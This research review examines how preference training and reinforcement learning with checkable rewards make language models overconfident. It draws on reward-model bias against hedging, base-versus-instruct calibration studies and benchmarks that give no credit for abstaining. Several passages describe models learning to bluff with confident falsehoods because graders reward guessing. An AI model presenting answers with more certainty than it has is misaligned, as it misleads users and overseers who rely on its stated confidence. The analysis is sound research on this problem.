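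In an early study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score different openings to an answer about a country's capital. Plain openings, which don't mention certainty, averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. The openings had no answer attached, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to complete replies.

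Zhou and colleagues then looked at the human comparisons behind this reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95 against 2.72 per cent. The raters were biased against hedging but did not favour emphatic phrases. Both differences are small compared with those in the reward scores.

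This bias matters because readers treat a plain statement as a confident one, so a model that drops its hedges will sound sure even if it never says it is. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran with 25 people, players relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on answers with emphatic ones.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested numerical confidence scores instead of phrases. They took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and gave each answer a random score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When the same answer appeared with a high and a low score, the reward models consistently rewarded the high-confidence version more, whether the answer was the good or the bad one in its pair. The models were also noticeably worse at telling good answers from bad when the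 bad answers had high scores and the good ones had low scores.

They proposed two remedies for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. One retrains the reward model to favour high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(c - 0.5)$$

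Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the answer with its confidence statement removed, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of rewards, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and an answer that scores one point below average loses 0.8.

Their results for ordinary PPO are more mixed than their summary suggests. They write that PPO worsened calibration compared with supervised fine-tuning, but for Llama 3 8B the ECE of stated confidence fell in nine of twelve comparisons. On GSM8K with chain-of-thought, ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 while accuracy rose from 55 to 74 per cent. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, or about 98 per cent before and nearly 100 per cent after. The calibration error fell because the model got better at mathematics, while its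 stated confidence was already too high to rise much further.

The remedies lowered ECE further but didn't always improve ranking. On science questions answered directly, retraining the reward model cut Llama's ECE from 0.068 to 0.027, but AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61.

Newer reward models are also biased against hedged answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model Zhou and colleagues had used and four others at or near the state of the art. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave the plain one the higher reward significantly more often, though the hedged one is less misleading. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6 per cent on average.

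Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by subtracting the direction in the reward model's internal activations that corresponds to hedging. A related correction for stated confidence needed tuning for each model. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the confidence a model rewarded and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another.

Raters' mistakes may be part of the cause. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, reports that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. If so, some of the extra reward for a confident tone comes from raters who sincerely believed the confident answer was correct.

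This evidence makes a tone bonus in the reward quite likely, but there is less support for the claim that the bonus changes a language model's probabilities over different answers. Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence rather than those probabilities, and Fein and colleagues did not train language models with the rewards they tested.

### How far real training departs from the formula

The formula describes where training would end up if it could set the probability of every answer to every question separately. Real training adjusts one set of weights for all questions, so a reward for confident cooking advice might change how the model answers medical questions. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO approximates the formula when the model is flexible enough and training runs close to convergence. Developers may well stop earlier, and probabilities would then move less than in the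 worked cases.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that preference training usually starts from the supervised fine-tuned model, not the base model. The worked cases assume that the fine-tuned model is calibrated. The Mistral comparison offers some support for that assumption, but only for one family of models.

The cases also assume that the reward adds no information to what the model already has. But a reward model, or a careful rater with a reference book, may be able to identify the right answer. Training can then shift probability towards that answer, and confidence and accuracy can rise together. Rewards from automatic checks are the clearest example.

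Finally, raters differ in reliability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a factor for each rater's reliability. The factor can be negative for raters who tend to choose the worse answer. With a true gap of 1, a rater with a factor of 2 picks the better answer 88 per cent of the time, and one with a factor of 0.5 does so 62 per cent of the time. The same votes could come from reliable raters judging a small gap or less reliable raters judging a large one. The reward in the exponent is therefore an estimate, and any error in it is also divided by $\beta$.

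These departures make the exact figures unreliable as predictions, but the predicted direction matches the evidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) traces most of the miscalibration in six open models to post-training.

### What it would take to undo the change

If the formula held exactly, one could run it backwards. For two answers to the same question,

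$$\log\frac{\pi_0(s_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(s_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi^*(s_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(s_2 \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,s_1) - r(x,s_2)}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right is available to anyone who can see the model's probabilities. The second requires the reward and $\beta$, which developers rarely publish. Without them, a single observed probability is compatible with very different starting points. Suppose an outsider sees 0.917 for the first of two answers and knows that the reward was the chance of being right, possibly with a tone bonus:

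| $\beta$ | Tone bonus of 0.25 | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | None | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | None | 0.67 |
| 1 | None | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | For this answer | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | For the other answer | 0.70 |

The effect of training on one kind of reward is easy to reverse. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows that adding the starting model's own log-probability to the reward has the same effect as changing that model's temperature. If the reward is only that log-probability, the trained model's distribution is proportional to $\pi_0^{\,1+1/\beta}$, and applying a temperature of $1 + 1/\beta$ to the probabilities of whole answers restores the starting model's distribution.

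Preference training could naturally have the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose raters always pick the right answer from pairs in which exactly one is right, but the reward model can predict the right answer only as well as a calibrated starting model can. The Bradley–Terry reward then equals the starting model's log-probability up to a constant, so training on it would lower the effective temperature. An outsider could use some labelled answers to find the temperature setting that reverses this.

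The reward in the first worked case is close to this. A temperature of 6 turns 0.917 back into 0.599, but it also turns the assured coin toss from 0.924 into 0.603, which is still higher. A temperature can undo sharpening, but it can't undo a preference for some answers over others that started with the same probability.

Publishing the reward model and $\beta$ would help, though not as much as one might hope. The reward applies to finished answers, while most services that return probabilities do so token by token. The new probability of the next token $w$ after a partial answer $s_{<i}$ is

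$$\pi^*(w \mid s_{<i}, x) \propto \pi_0(w \mid s_{<i}, x)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r/\beta} \,\middle|\, s_{<i}, w\right]$$

The expectation is taken over every way the starting model might have finished the answer. Undoing the change for one token would require sampling many continuations from the starting model, and an outsider may not have access to that model either.

Someone with the starting model can read $\pi_0$ directly. They can also compare the two models to recover the reward that training actually followed, since $r/\beta$ equals $\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a constant for each question. Releasing the model from before preference training would therefore be more useful for measuring uncertainty than releasing the reward.

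## What measurements before and after post-training show

Developers can compare a model before and after preference training, and two of them published such comparisons early on. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic ran what they called a quick experiment on models that RLHF had made more helpful and harmless. The models' probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

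On a question with two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 0.97 into 0.80. The same temperature worked on all three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities. Earlier work on gender bias also suggested this, since RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model at a lower temperature.

The experiment covered only one early training recipe, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a less encouraging result. Adjusting the temperature of a DPO model reduced its calibration error from 0.195 to 0.113, leaving more than half of the error.

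Calibration measured before post-training also depends on the prompt. Kadavath's base models were well calibrated when the prompt listed lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made their calibration noticeably worse.

### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. It plots the model's calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using the probability the model assigns to an option's letter as its confidence in that option. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, so a loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the increase.

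An error of 0.074 sounds small, but the plots count all four options of every question, which limits how large the error can get. Suppose a model always gives one letter a probability of 1 and is right on a share $a$ of the questions. A quarter of the options then have a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of $a$. The rest have a confidence of 0 and are right in $(1-a)/3$ of cases. The error is

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{4}(1-a) + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1-a}{3} = \frac{1-a}{2}$$

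GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on the whole of MMLU. A model with that accuracy and complete certainty on every question would have a calibration error of 0.068 over all the answer options. If OpenAI computed the error in its plots over all the options, the post-trained model was about as miscalibrated as that. The comparison is rough because accuracy on the part of MMLU in the plots may have been different.

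The plots can't show which part of post-training worsened calibration, because OpenAI withheld the details of its training method. They also cover only single-letter answers, so they don't show what happened to the probabilities of sentences.

### Six base models and their instruct versions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied six open models with both base and instruct versions, reading the probabilities each version assigned to the four answer letters on MMLU. They tested each instruct model twice, once with the plain-text prompt they gave the base model and once with the chat template, the fixed markup that separates a user's messages from the model's replies.

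| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruct, plain prompt | ECE, instruct, chat template | Share of wrong answers, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
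| Mean | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.271 |

Calibration got worse in all six pairs, although accuracy rose by 4.8 points on average. Post-training itself accounts for about five-sixths of the increase in calibration error, and the chat template accounts for the rest. The instruct versions had been through every stage of their developers' post-training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of RLHF.

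The last column helps in interpreting the others, because a model that is completely certain of every answer has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. Both Gemma models are at or near that limit, and the Qwen models are not far from it. The Llama models are at about half the limit, so post-training evidently doesn't push every family equally far toward it.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but the figures fit only if they scored just the top answer. By the formula above, scoring all four would have given Gemma 3 4B an error of only about 0.21, even if it had been completely certain of every answer. GPT-4's 0.074 would therefore be roughly twice as large on this table's scale.

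### Answers presented as the model's own

The same study tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. The researchers put a question and a candidate answer into a conversation, placing the answer in either the model's own turn or the user's message. They then asked for the model's confidence as P(True), a percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

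Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when it appeared as the user's, by an average of 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for phrases. Calibration error was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The effect also appeared on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options, and in GPT-5.2, where the gap in confidence was 0.08 to 0.22. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, since a sycophantic model should favour the user's answer.

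Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a fix that needs no retraining: paste the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely the answer is to be right. This is easy to do and works through an ordinary chat interface. But it's unclear how much it improves the model's judgement, because the model's confidence is so far too high that almost anything that lowers it will improve calibration. On MMLU, the confidences for the four options should add up to 100 per cent. They added up to between 198 and 315 per cent when the answers appeared as the model's own, and to between 135 and 243 per cent when they appeared as the user's.

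The study reports no AUROC, which would show whether the change of speaker affects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its plots show no clear difference between the effect on confidence in right answers and the effect on confidence in wrong ones. The prompts also differed slightly in wording. For percentages, one used "your answer" and the other "the answer", so the speaker's role may not explain the whole gap.

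### Further RLHF on a 70-billion-parameter model

Those results concern answer letters and direct questions about confidence. For free-text answers, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B with Nemotron, a variant with additional RLHF, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They sampled 16 answers to each of 200 short factual questions from SimpleQA at temperature 0.5, and used the agreement among the answers as the measure of confidence.

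Calibration improved slightly with RLHF, with the error falling from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is about chance. Both can happen at once because calibration error measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, while AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Matta and colleagues also checked whether confidence in a two-step question equals confidence in the first step times confidence in the second, as the rules of probability require. The average gap between the two values grew by 15 per cent with RLHF.

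The paper concludes that alignment training produces confident outputs by directly sacrificing the accuracy of uncertainty estimates. The evidence for this is thin, because the "before" model had probably already been through post-training. Its scores of 0.591 and 0.365 are identical to those the paper lists for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and Llama 3.1 70B doesn't appear in the list of tested models.

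The sample is also small. With 200 questions, each counted once, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of at least 0.04, and the difference between two such AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.06. A fall of 0.09 is then only about 1.5 standard errors. This calculation is rough because it ignores the repeated answers and the fact that both models were given the same questions. Excluding refusals could also affect the comparison, because variants that decline different questions are scored on different sets.

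### How lost variety weakens agreement and semantic entropy

We would still expect AUROC to fall if RLHF makes a model's answers less varied. In the previous section's worked case, a reward for correct answers raised a probability from 0.7 to 0.992 but kept the questions in the same order of probability, so anyone who could read the exact probabilities could rank the questions as well as before.

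Someone who can only draw ten samples loses nearly everything. The chance that all ten agree is $p^{10}$, where $p$ is the probability of the top answer:

| Chance that the top answer is right | All ten agree, before training | All ten agree, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 99.96% |

Suppose the top answer is right 70 per cent of the time for half of the questions and 90 per cent of the time for the other half. Ranking the questions by the exact probabilities gives an AUROC of 0.66 both before and after training. Ranking them by the share of ten samples that give the top answer yields 0.62 before training and 0.51 after it. Semantic entropy fails in the same way, because it is zero whenever all the samples agree. Drawing twenty samples would barely help, because after training the two kinds of question differ only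 in how often a very rare alternative appears.

Measurements of variety support parts of this account. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed, so the overconfidence they found in instruct models is one sign of low variety in meaning. Matta and colleagues measured variety in wording and found that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters produced 40 per cent more varied phrases over 16 answers than one with 70 billion. Both were instruct models, so size affects variety too, and low variety in a large model doesn't prove that RLHF caused it. Neither study counted distinct answers before and after a single RLHF run.

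Evidence also suggests that agreement among sampled answers can remain useful after post-training. In the main experiment by Matta and colleagues, with 1,500 SimpleQA questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.825 for a heavily post-trained Qwen reasoning model. Smaller tests gave 0.74 for both Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 14B. The loss of variety seems to depend on the model and the training recipe, so a user would have to test for it.

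### One model, three kinds of further training

Different models are trained on different data, so comparing them can't show what the training objective does. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) comes closer by comparing three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each trained for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks. One copy was trained with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO, and one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and favours those with above-average rewards.

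On the classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, it was a version of P(True) with "Yes" and "No" as the options. These are averages over the seven tasks:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

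According to the paper's summary, GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but its figures show that calibration error fell under both. AUROC stayed level with GRPO and dropped slightly with DPO. The starting model had been through reinforcement learning, so it was already poorly calibrated.

Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration errors to higher accuracy, which fits the results on some tasks well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 15.6 to 12.3 per cent under GRPO, and the calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.120. The model was nearly certain of its answers both before and after training, so fewer wrong answers would lower its calibration error.

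That explanation doesn't fit the trivia results, where GRPO left accuracy at 54 per cent but the error fell from 0.255 to 0.191. The researchers sorted each version's answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. The next table shows the accuracy and average confidence for six of those groups.

| Group, from least to most confident | Starting model | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
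| 1 | 17% right, 0.00 | 5% right, 0.12 | 14% right, 0.00 |
| 4 | 34% right, 0.98 | 23% right, 0.31 | 30% right, 0.00 |
| 5 | 45% right, 1.00 | 44% right, 0.46 | 44% right, 0.01 |
| 6 | 59% right, 1.00 | 64% right, 0.64 | 67% right, 0.96 |
| 7 | 74% right, 1.00 | 81% right, 0.78 | 79% right, 1.00 |
| 10 | 94% right, 1.00 | 98% right, 0.94 | 96% right, 1.00 |

After GRPO, confidence jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 where accuracy passes one half. The reward explains the jump. The training data included examples of judging whether an answer was correct, with a reward of 1 for a right judgement and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the model says "Yes" with probability $p$, its expected reward is

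$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-q) + p\,(2q-1)$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so the best choice is always an extreme, 1 if $q$ is above one half and 0 if it is below. Under the log loss of supervised training, the best choice is $p = q$. A penalty for moving away from the starting model could soften the jump, but it was tiny in this experiment ($\beta = 0.001$). By the formula from the previous section, a judgement with a 51 per cent chance of being right would gain 20 in log-odds if training ran to its optimum.

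The loss of intermediate confidence values makes confidence thresholds less useful in practice. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25 to 31 per cent. With the supervised version, the share rose from 2 to 84 per cent. At a threshold of 0.7, the supervised version searched for 58 per cent of questions and achieved 95 per cent of the accuracy gain from searching every time.

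The test favoured the supervised version because its training examples came from the same seven tasks and included labelled cases of the yes-or-no judgement that later served as the confidence score. Good calibration on those tasks doesn't guarantee good calibration on others. The experiment also used no human preferences. GRPO's rewards came from automatic checks, and DPO's rejected answers were random wrong labels or, for mathematics and trivia, empty text. The experiment therefore measures how the training objectives affect confidence, without any added effect from raters preferring assured answers.

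### Whether stated confidence escapes the damage

If post-training makes a model's token probabilities unreliable, asking the model to state its confidence as a number might avoid the problem. Tian and colleagues tested this idea in a 2023 study. The study mainly compares stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, because most of the services it used didn't return token probabilities, though people often cite it as a comparison with those probabilities.

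The table averages the calibration errors over trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA. In the last column, the prompt required four guesses with a probability for each, and the score is for the best guess.

| Model | Sampled agreement | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
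| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for several guesses, likely because listing alternatives makes the model divide its confidence among them. Stating a number for a single guess helped modestly in four models and made Claude 1 slightly worse.

The decoding rule may also have weakened the baseline for Claude. Tian and colleagues used each service's default settings, which were top-p 1 for the OpenAI models and 0.7 for Claude. The lower value cuts off more unlikely answers, which inflates agreement among the sampled answers.

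Better calibration didn't reliably come with better ranking of answers by confidence. The study measured selective accuracy, the average accuracy of a system that answers only the share of questions it is most confident about. With four guesses, GPT-4's selective accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA but hardly changed on trivia or science questions. Claude 1's fell on all three.

Later tests have mostly been unfavourable to stated confidence. In the 1,500-question experiment by Matta and colleagues, the results were:

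| Score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| P(True) | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Sampled agreement | 0.251 | 0.825 |

This reverses the 2023 ranking. The Qwen model reported near-certainty on almost every SimpleQA question, and the questions are hard enough that the model was often wrong. The same habit would look far less damaging on trivia that a model mostly gets right. The calibration error here is a root mean square, which weights large gaps more heavily than ECE does, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2023.

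Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report an average error of 0.61 for the confidence percentages stated by instruct models with the chat template, against 0.39 for base models. The 0.61 is partly due to the study's design, which asked for confidence in each of the four options in turn. Three-quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, so a model that always said 95 per cent would have an error of 0.70. The comparison between base and instruct versions is fair, but the 0.61 is weak evidence of how a model rates an answer it chose itself.

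Newer commercial models have the problem too. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports errors of 0.27 to 0.62 in the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano on tasks such as rating a text's humour or emotional tone, before any recalibration on labelled examples. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is still worth trying when nothing else is available, preferably with several guesses, but the 2023 result doesn't justify taking that number at face value.

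### Why the results seem to disagree

The studies' results conflict less when sorted by starting point and by the property measured. In this table, "tokens" refers to the probability of an answer's letter, label or text, or of a yes-or-no verdict on the answer, and "meaning" refers to agreement among sampled answers.

| Study | Comparison | Score | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
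| Kadavath and colleagues | Before and after RLHF | Tokens | Worse, largely repairable | Not reported |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 before and after post-training | Tokens | Worse | Not reported |
| Tian and colleagues | Llama 70B before and after RLHF | Tokens | Generally worse | Generally worse |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Six base and instruct pairs | Tokens and words | Worse | Not reported |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral 7B, base to DPO | Meaning | Worse | Not reported |
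| Matta and colleagues | Llama 70B, further RLHF | Meaning | Slightly better | Down to chance |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, further GRPO | Tokens | Slightly better | Unchanged |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, further DPO | Tokens | Slightly better | Slightly worse |

Every comparison that starts from a model before preference training finds that calibration is worse afterward. The studies that find an improvement all started from a model that had already been through post-training, or probably had. When a model is already nearly certain of everything, more training can hardly raise its confidence, and any gain in accuracy narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

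*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports a result that seems to contradict OpenAI's plots. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55 per cent of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale. Here too, higher accuracy could explain much of the difference, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to be overconfident.

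The evidence that post-training harms discrimination is weaker. It rests mainly on the Llama 70B comparison by Tian and colleagues, whose measure partly reflects accuracy, and on the 200-question test by Matta and colleagues. Hashimoto and colleagues, however, found that RLHF did no general harm to rankings based on sequence log-probability. Both could be true, since training can preserve the order of the probabilities while removing the variety that sampling-based measures rely on. Testing this would require measuring the AUROC of one model's token probabilities and of its sampled agreement on the same questions at each stage from base to RLHF. None of these studies did so.

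## Training on checkable answers and long reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with an automatic check, so people's preference for confident answers doesn't affect the reward. The check usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong guess therefore gets the same reward as "I don't know", which alone can make a model overconfident.

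### When answering pays

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or no answer scores 0, an answer with probability $q$ of being right scores $q$ on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than declining whenever $q$ is above 0. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so it scores about 1/365 on average.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the expected score from answering is $q - (1-q)L$, which is positive only when $q > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the grader sets the penalty to

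$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last column below shows what a model can expect from giving an answer that has a 60 per cent chance of being right:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty $L$ | Expected score at $q = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The 1-or-0 reward also pushes the model toward a single answer, as the reward for being right did in the worked example of preference training. The model gets the most reward by always giving its most likely answer, which removes the variation between samples that sampled agreement and semantic entropy measure. A KL penalty would limit this effect, but some RLVR recipes leave it out.

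### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Their account starts with pretraining, where they show that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and prove that

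$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{valid}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of generated statements that are wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{valid}}$ is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of plausible valid and wrong statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. No classifier can recognise a birthday it has never seen, so a calibrated base model must get such birthdays wrong. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be wrong on at least about 20 per cent of birthdays.

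The bound also implies that a model that never errs must have a large $\delta$. Its confidence can still be well calibrated, because $\delta$ compares the text a model generates with the text it learned from. A model that replaces doubtful birthdays with "I don't know" no longer matches its training text, but its confidence in the answers it gives can match its accuracy perfectly.

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They propose that benchmarks state the penalty for errors in each question, so that a model can decide when to decline.

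Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a follow-up paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. As a safeguard, each model answered each question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent, which amounts to sampled agreement with two samples. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the reported scores, since with a penalty of 1 the score equals right answers minus wrong ones.

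| Model | Right, without and with safeguard | Wrong, without and with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and about two-thirds of each model's errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, the score most benchmarks report. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. This is strong evidence of overconfidence, and it can be collected without access to the models' probabilities.

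The idea that right-or-wrong grading encourages bluffing is old, as the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge points out in *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The new claim is that changing training and evaluation could fix the problem. The *Nature* experiment doesn't test this claim directly, because it changed prompts and didn't train any models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing it. It added to RLVR a reward for declining to answer, and found that a moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

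Other critics see grading as only one cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that grading amplifies errors that would occur anyway, and that preference training also rewards confident fabrication. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger rival account, a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both claims can be true, because the proof defines hallucination as any mismatch between the model and the true answer, which seems to count "I don't know" as a failure.

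Kalai and colleagues themselves raise a more practical objection, that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to decline to answer when the prompt specifies a penalty but keep bluffing in ordinary conversation. The SimpleQA experiment does not rule this out.

### Confidence during RLVR

A benchmark influences a model only through its developers' choices, but RLVR uses the same grading rule as the training signal. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the effect of this training on mathematics problems. Before they did any training, every model they tested on the AMC competitions of 2023 and 2024 had a calibration error above 0.3. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

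These are averages over five sets of competition problems:

| Confidence score | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues describe the result as a degeneration of calibration, although the calibration error fell for both scores. They base this on a second measure, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. Under the paper's formula, it can never exceed ECE, but the reported values often do, so they probably averaged over only the answers in those bins.

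ECE probably fell for the same reason as in the earlier GRPO comparison, where a nearly certain model became more accurate. Training more clearly harmed discrimination, as AUROC fell for both scores and stated confidence afterward barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

In RLVR without a term to preserve variety, any mixture of right responses earns the full reward, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they also offer a proof that the model must put all probability on a single response. Earning the full reward does require giving no probability to wrong responses to the training questions. A model that has learned to commit so completely may do the same on new questions, where its choice can be wrong.

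### What the final answer's probability leaves out

RLVR usually trains models to write out their reasoning first, and this changes what the answer's token probability measures. Let $z$ be a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer $a$. The chance of getting that answer to question $x$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, z)$$

An estimator that uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens after one reasoning trace measures only how likely the answer is given that trace. It misses the uncertainty that comes from different traces reaching different conclusions. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's traces conclude that the answer is 42 and the rest conclude that it is 36. Once a trace has reached its conclusion, the model copies it into the answer with a probability of perhaps 0.99. The estimator then assigns a confidence of 0.99 to every answer, including the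 40 per cent that are 36.

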